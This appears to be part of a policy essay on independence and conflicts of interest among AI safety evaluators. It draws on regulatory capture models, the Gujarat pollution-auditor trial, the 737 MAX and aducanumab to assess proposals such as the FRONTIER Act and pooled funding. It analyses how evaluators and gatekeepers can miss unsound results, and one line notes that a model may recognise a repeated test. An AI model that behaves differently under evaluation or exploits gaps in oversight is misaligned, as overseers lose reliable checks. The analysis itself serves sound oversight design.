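Correlation between the two bodies reduces both the benefit and the harm of adding the second. Two fully independent bodies stop 16 more of every 100 unsound reassuring results than one body would, but they also lose 9 more of every 100 sound warnings. If accepting an unsound reassuring result is as harmful as losing a sound warning, the second body helps as long as there are at least 9 unsound reassuring results for every 16 sound warnings.

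Dropping a warning only when both bodies reject it avoids most of the loss. Under this rule, two independent bodies lose 1% of sound warnings, and two bodies with a correlation of 0.5 lose 5.5%. However, more false alarms also survive.

The table understates the harm a shared payer can do because it holds each body's miss rate fixed. A payer who wants to launch gives both bodies a reason to check less carefully. If that raises each miss rate to 40%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 28% of unsound reassuring results get through both bodies. A single body with no stake in the launch would let through 20%.

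Honest bodies can have correlated errors too. Their staff may have learned the same methods or rely on the same log, which the developer has edited. A company could estimate the correlation by putting the same known bad results into both bodies' files. If each body missed 20 of 100 bad results, and 12 of those were missed by both, the correlation would be about 0.5.

### When dividing regulators makes them harder to capture

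Economists have studied a more deliberate way for two checks to fail, in which the company being checked rewards a checker for staying silent. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole analysed an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes learns something about the worker that the owner can't observe, and the worker may offer a favour to keep it quiet. To get honest reports, the owner has to make reporting worth more to the supervisor than any favour the worker would offer. For an evaluator, that favour might be another contract, early access to the next model or a job, rather than cash.

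Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended this reasoning to regulators in *Separation of Regulators Against Capture* (1999). In their model, each of two regulators learns only part of what a company would like to hide, and neither knows what the other has found. Each regulator's silence is therefore worth less to the company, because the other may still expose it. Separating the regulators in this way makes it cheaper to keep both honest.

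A much cruder example than theirs shows why. Suppose a developer gains $10 million if an unsound reassuring result gets through, and a single honest body would miss it 20% of the time. Corrupting that body raises the chance to 100%, which is worth $8 million to the developer, so honesty is the body's better choice only if it stands to lose more than that in its licence, reputation or future fees.

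With two independent bodies, the flawed result gets through 4% of the time if both are honest. Corrupting one raises this only to 20%, because the other will probably catch the flaw. That increase is worth just $1.6 million to the developer, so each body needs far less at stake to resist corruption.

The advantage of separation disappears if the two bodies can share what they know and enforce side deals, because they then act like one regulator who knows what both know. Corrupting both is worth $9.6 million to the developer, and bodies with $1.6 million each at stake would accept a little over $3.2 million between them. To resist a joint offer, they would need $9.6 million at stake in total, which is more than the single body needed.

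Even without bribery, two evaluators who share a funder and expect to work together next year might each learn not to embarrass the other. Banning all contact would be a mistake, since a gatekeeper and a weigher also need to correct each other's errors. They could do so in writing, in the release file, much as US agency staff who have prosecuted a case may advise on its outcome only in public.

### Changing who pays pollution auditors in Gujarat

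The best evidence that payment affects honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But some auditors were apparently inventing readings. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000.

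Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
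- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the same engineers recheck some of those plants to measure honesty under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. In the starkest example, from a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did.

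The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Side payments can easily undermine higher pay on its own, and rechecking without the other changes gives auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants still choose them, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries.

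Pollution is easier to remeasure than an AI model's behaviour. An engineer can put a probe in the same pipe ten days later, but a model may recognise a repeated test or behave differently by chance. The closest equivalent for AI would be to rerun a random sample of tests on a saved copy of the model and allow for normal variation between runs.

Gujarat already had two popular remedies in place when the trial began. It limited how long an auditor could serve the same plant and threatened to revoke dishonest auditors' certificates, but much of the reporting was still false.

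### Experts who favour the side that hired them

A flat fee may not be enough when the work requires judgment. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some, chosen at random, to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Nobody's pay depended on the scores.

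The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. On a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires much interpretation, the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. It was smaller on a tool that mostly counts facts such as age and earlier convictions.

These were averages, and many experts may have scored the files fairly. The experiment also can't separate a wish to please the client from the effect of briefly discussing the case with one side's lawyer. But the experts worked only briefly for an invented client, and an evaluator who has spent months with a developer's staff could plausibly feel more loyalty.

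Some AI tests leave less room for this bias than others. Scoring a hacking test takes little judgment, but deciding whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive takes more, as scoring the psychopathy checklist does. A gatekeeper who distrusts a grader's loyalties could ask someone who doesn't know which company made the model to regrade the transcripts.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

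Boeing can't approve its own aircraft, but its employees do much of the approval work. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's engineers to check their employer's designs against safety rules on the agency's behalf.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading, and pilots had not been trained to deal with it.

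In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found no evidence that Boeing gave the FAA this result, although some of the Boeing engineers authorised to represent the agency knew of it. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

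The FAA was structurally and financially independent of Boeing and still missed the danger, partly because it depended on Boeing for information. In the model's terms, the engineers and the agency made the same mistake because both worked from the company's account of MCAS. Even if the FAA had had more power to reject the aircraft, its staff would not have known about the simulator test.

There are serious arguments for delegation. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was sound in principle and that the FAA should improve it. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than an outsider could.

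Congress kept delegation but changed the incentives. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers, protects their right to speak to the agency directly, and makes it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with their work. The same protections would suit an AI company's safety staff. The law does not change who pays the engineers or decides their promotions.

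### The FDA, Biogen and aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, a high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. FDA staff then worked closely with the company to understand why the results differed.

A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the two sides had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. They also jointly wrote a briefing document for the outside experts who would advise on the drug. The investigators called the process "rife with irregularities".

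The joint document could have led the advisers to repeat the staff's mistakes, since it presented the company's and the agency's interpretations together. However, an FDA statistician who disagreed put his objections in an appendix. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, none said yes, and one was uncertain.

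The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It relied on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a sign of likely benefit. The agency had not asked its advisers to vote on that basis, and three of them resigned.

The agency argued that it has to talk to companies often to get the information it needs, and an internal review found the contacts appropriate in the circumstances. It also maintained that the decision rested on the scientific evidence. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease at the time. Supporters could later point to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, which slowed decline modestly in a large trial.

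The confusing data gave FDA staff a fair reason for contact with Biogen, but not for a joint document. They could have questioned the company 115 times and still written their own account for the advisers. Lecanemab's success also doesn't show that the evidence for aducanumab was good enough in 2021. (Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would drop aducanumab.) But nobody can know whether the FDA would have decided differently with less contact. The statistician and the advisers noticed the weakness in the evidence, and their independence helped put it on record, but they had no power to stop the approval.

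### What AI evaluators depend on

Developers have influence over outside evaluators through all four kinds of dependence, though different evaluators are exposed in different ways.

Money is the most visible shared incentive. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, although Anthropic accepts that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

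Accenture therefore has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy. Arthur Andersen was in the same position with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It audited Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. These incentives don't prove that Accenture will soften its findings, but Accenture should have to show how it will avoid doing so.

An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still depend on access to its models. METR takes no payment from AI companies but disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship" with them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. A developer that dislikes a report could give METR less time with the next model.

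Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, so the body that weighs the evaluations may see only what the developer and the evaluator could agree on.

Career ties may be the hardest to remove. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern is reasonable, but METR's unflattering account of GPT-5.6 Sol and its doubts about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are some evidence against it.

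These ties can also make evaluators' mistakes correlated. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to an estimate cited by NPR. If the gatekeeper and the weigher both used to work at the same company, or both rely on the same nonprofit's tests, together they will catch fewer flaws than you would expect from the 4% figure.

No federal rule covers any of this yet. Outside audits still depend on the voluntary September accord, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

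### Would the FRONTIER Act's conflict rules work?

Under FRONTIER's July text, an auditor checks each year whether a developer followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results. These rules would prevent the most obvious forms of corruption, such as a bonus for a clean report.

Flat fees would still leave the auditor wanting repeat business. Suppose an audit brings in $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $7.5 million in expected revenue (30% of $25 million). Gujarat's plants could likewise pay a fixed price and hire a more lenient auditor next time. The experts in Murrie's experiment favoured one side even though their pay did not depend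 on their scores.

The bill is less specific about the IVOs, whose judgment of the framework itself matters more. It requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry before getting a licence, but leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The developer still chooses and hires its own IVO.

Other provisions could lead the IVO and the auditor to make some of the same mistakes. An IVO may hire specialist subcontractors, who must follow the same conflict rules. But nothing in sections 4 and 5 expressly prevents the auditor from using the same subcontractor, or one firm from serving a developer as both IVO and auditor. The field is so small that either could easily happen unless the regulations forbid it.

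The U.S. House of Representatives text also protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. It makes an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work or be unable to insure it, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill also removes most of the threat of a lawsuit, which would have given an IVO a reason to risk losing a client.

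The main safeguard left is the threat of losing the licence, which Fathom (2026) cites in its case for competing verifiers. That threat works only if somebody regularly checks the work, because waiting for a catastrophe would be too late. Gujarat's auditors misreported for years despite a similar threat. As a simple improvement, the Under Secretary could order repeats of a random 20% of assessments, as in the trial, and someone other than the original IVO should carry them out.

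### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than FRONTIER on several points:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
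- Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, subject only to short, limited redactions.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

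Accenture's arrangement, as NPR describes it, would probably fail the condition on other business. The right to speak to the board would address a problem like Boeing's, where a worrying result never reached the people who needed it. Using several evaluators should make their mistakes less correlated, and publishing their disagreements would help outsiders judge how much correlation remains.

The letter gives less detail on who should choose the evaluators. If each company picks its own panel, it can pick three lenient firms as easily as one. The letter's recommendations include disclosing and mitigating conflicts, but not a waiting period before an evaluator takes a job at a company it has assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting periods for moves in both directions, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.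 Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the problem from experience but also have a stake in how it is solved.

Both proposals also rely on disclosure, which can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Disclosure is still useful to a gatekeeper who can act on it, for example by ordering a second test, but a sentence disclosing a conflict in a system card is much weaker protection.

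### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Pooled funding comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay about 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. They estimate that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them after a set period.

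This removes the $7.5 million penalty for honesty in the example, because a developer can no longer drop a strict assessor. It would also help small organisations that can't afford to lose a client. But the best evaluators may prefer private arrangements if those pay much better. Anthropic's share of the planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expect from one company, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's money is for building capacity.

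Paying the gatekeeper and the weigher from one fund can also make them fail together. Developers compete with one another, but they all benefit if evaluators are lenient. If they could threaten to leave the fund, both bodies would have the same reason to avoid displeasing them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, provide the first money, which makes the fund's governance especially important. Compulsory contributions would help, as would giving the two bodies separate budgets and boards.

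Government funding has the same problem, because an administration that wanted a launch to go ahead or be stopped could pressure both bodies.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Money | Information | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER's yearly auditor | Developer | No financial interests or result-dependent fees | Access to the records it needs | Discloses staff conflicts; no waiting period |
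| FRONTIER's IVO | Developer, from licensed firms | Detailed rules left to regulation | Broad access; reports to government and developer together | Left to regulation |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Left open | No other significant business or result-dependent rewards | Access like a senior employee's | Protection from retaliation; no waiting period |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | The fund pays | Developer must still grant access | Rotation between companies |
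| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Central flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | No new rule |

Only the Gujarat trial's design has been tested, and its main features would suit an AI fund. The fund could assign evaluators by lottery and pay a second group to rerun some of the tests. The lottery would have to be limited to organisations with the right skills, since a cybersecurity firm can't evaluate advice on growing viruses. For some dangers only two or three organisations may qualify, and a determined developer could win favour with all of them.

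### What close contact buys

Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A gatekeeper that insisted on strict independence and rejected everyone with such a history might be left with people who couldn't recognise a badly run test. The European Food Safety Authority makes the same argument about scientists with links to industry.

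Evaluators kept at a distance from the developer also learn less. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training and ask an engineer why a run disappeared. An outsider given four days with the finished model can do neither, so a rule against embedding evaluators would make selective reporting easier to hide.

Suppose close contact between the two bodies halves each one's miss rate, from 20% to 10%, but makes their mistakes correlated. Two distant, fully independent bodies let through 4% of unsound reassuring results. The two close bodies let through less than that if their correlation is below one third. At a correlation of 0.5 they let through 5.5%, which is slightly worse. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, so we don't know whether closeness helps or hurts overall.

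The two bodies don't need to be equally close to the company. The people who run the tests need inside access, while a gatekeeper mostly needs the complete logs, the exact version of the model and the ability to order a repeat test. The testers could therefore work inside the company and the gatekeeper elsewhere, with a different funder. The gatekeeper would then have the testers' knowledge without working alongside the launch team.

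The arrangement depends on complete logs, as the 737 MAX shows. The gatekeeper would need its own copy, made automatically as each test runs, and the testers would need a way to contact the gatekeeper without asking a manager. A gatekeeper that reads the same team's work every month may also gradually come to trust it too much. Changing the gatekeeper's staff from time to time would help, but the gatekeeper would lose some of the expertise they had built up.
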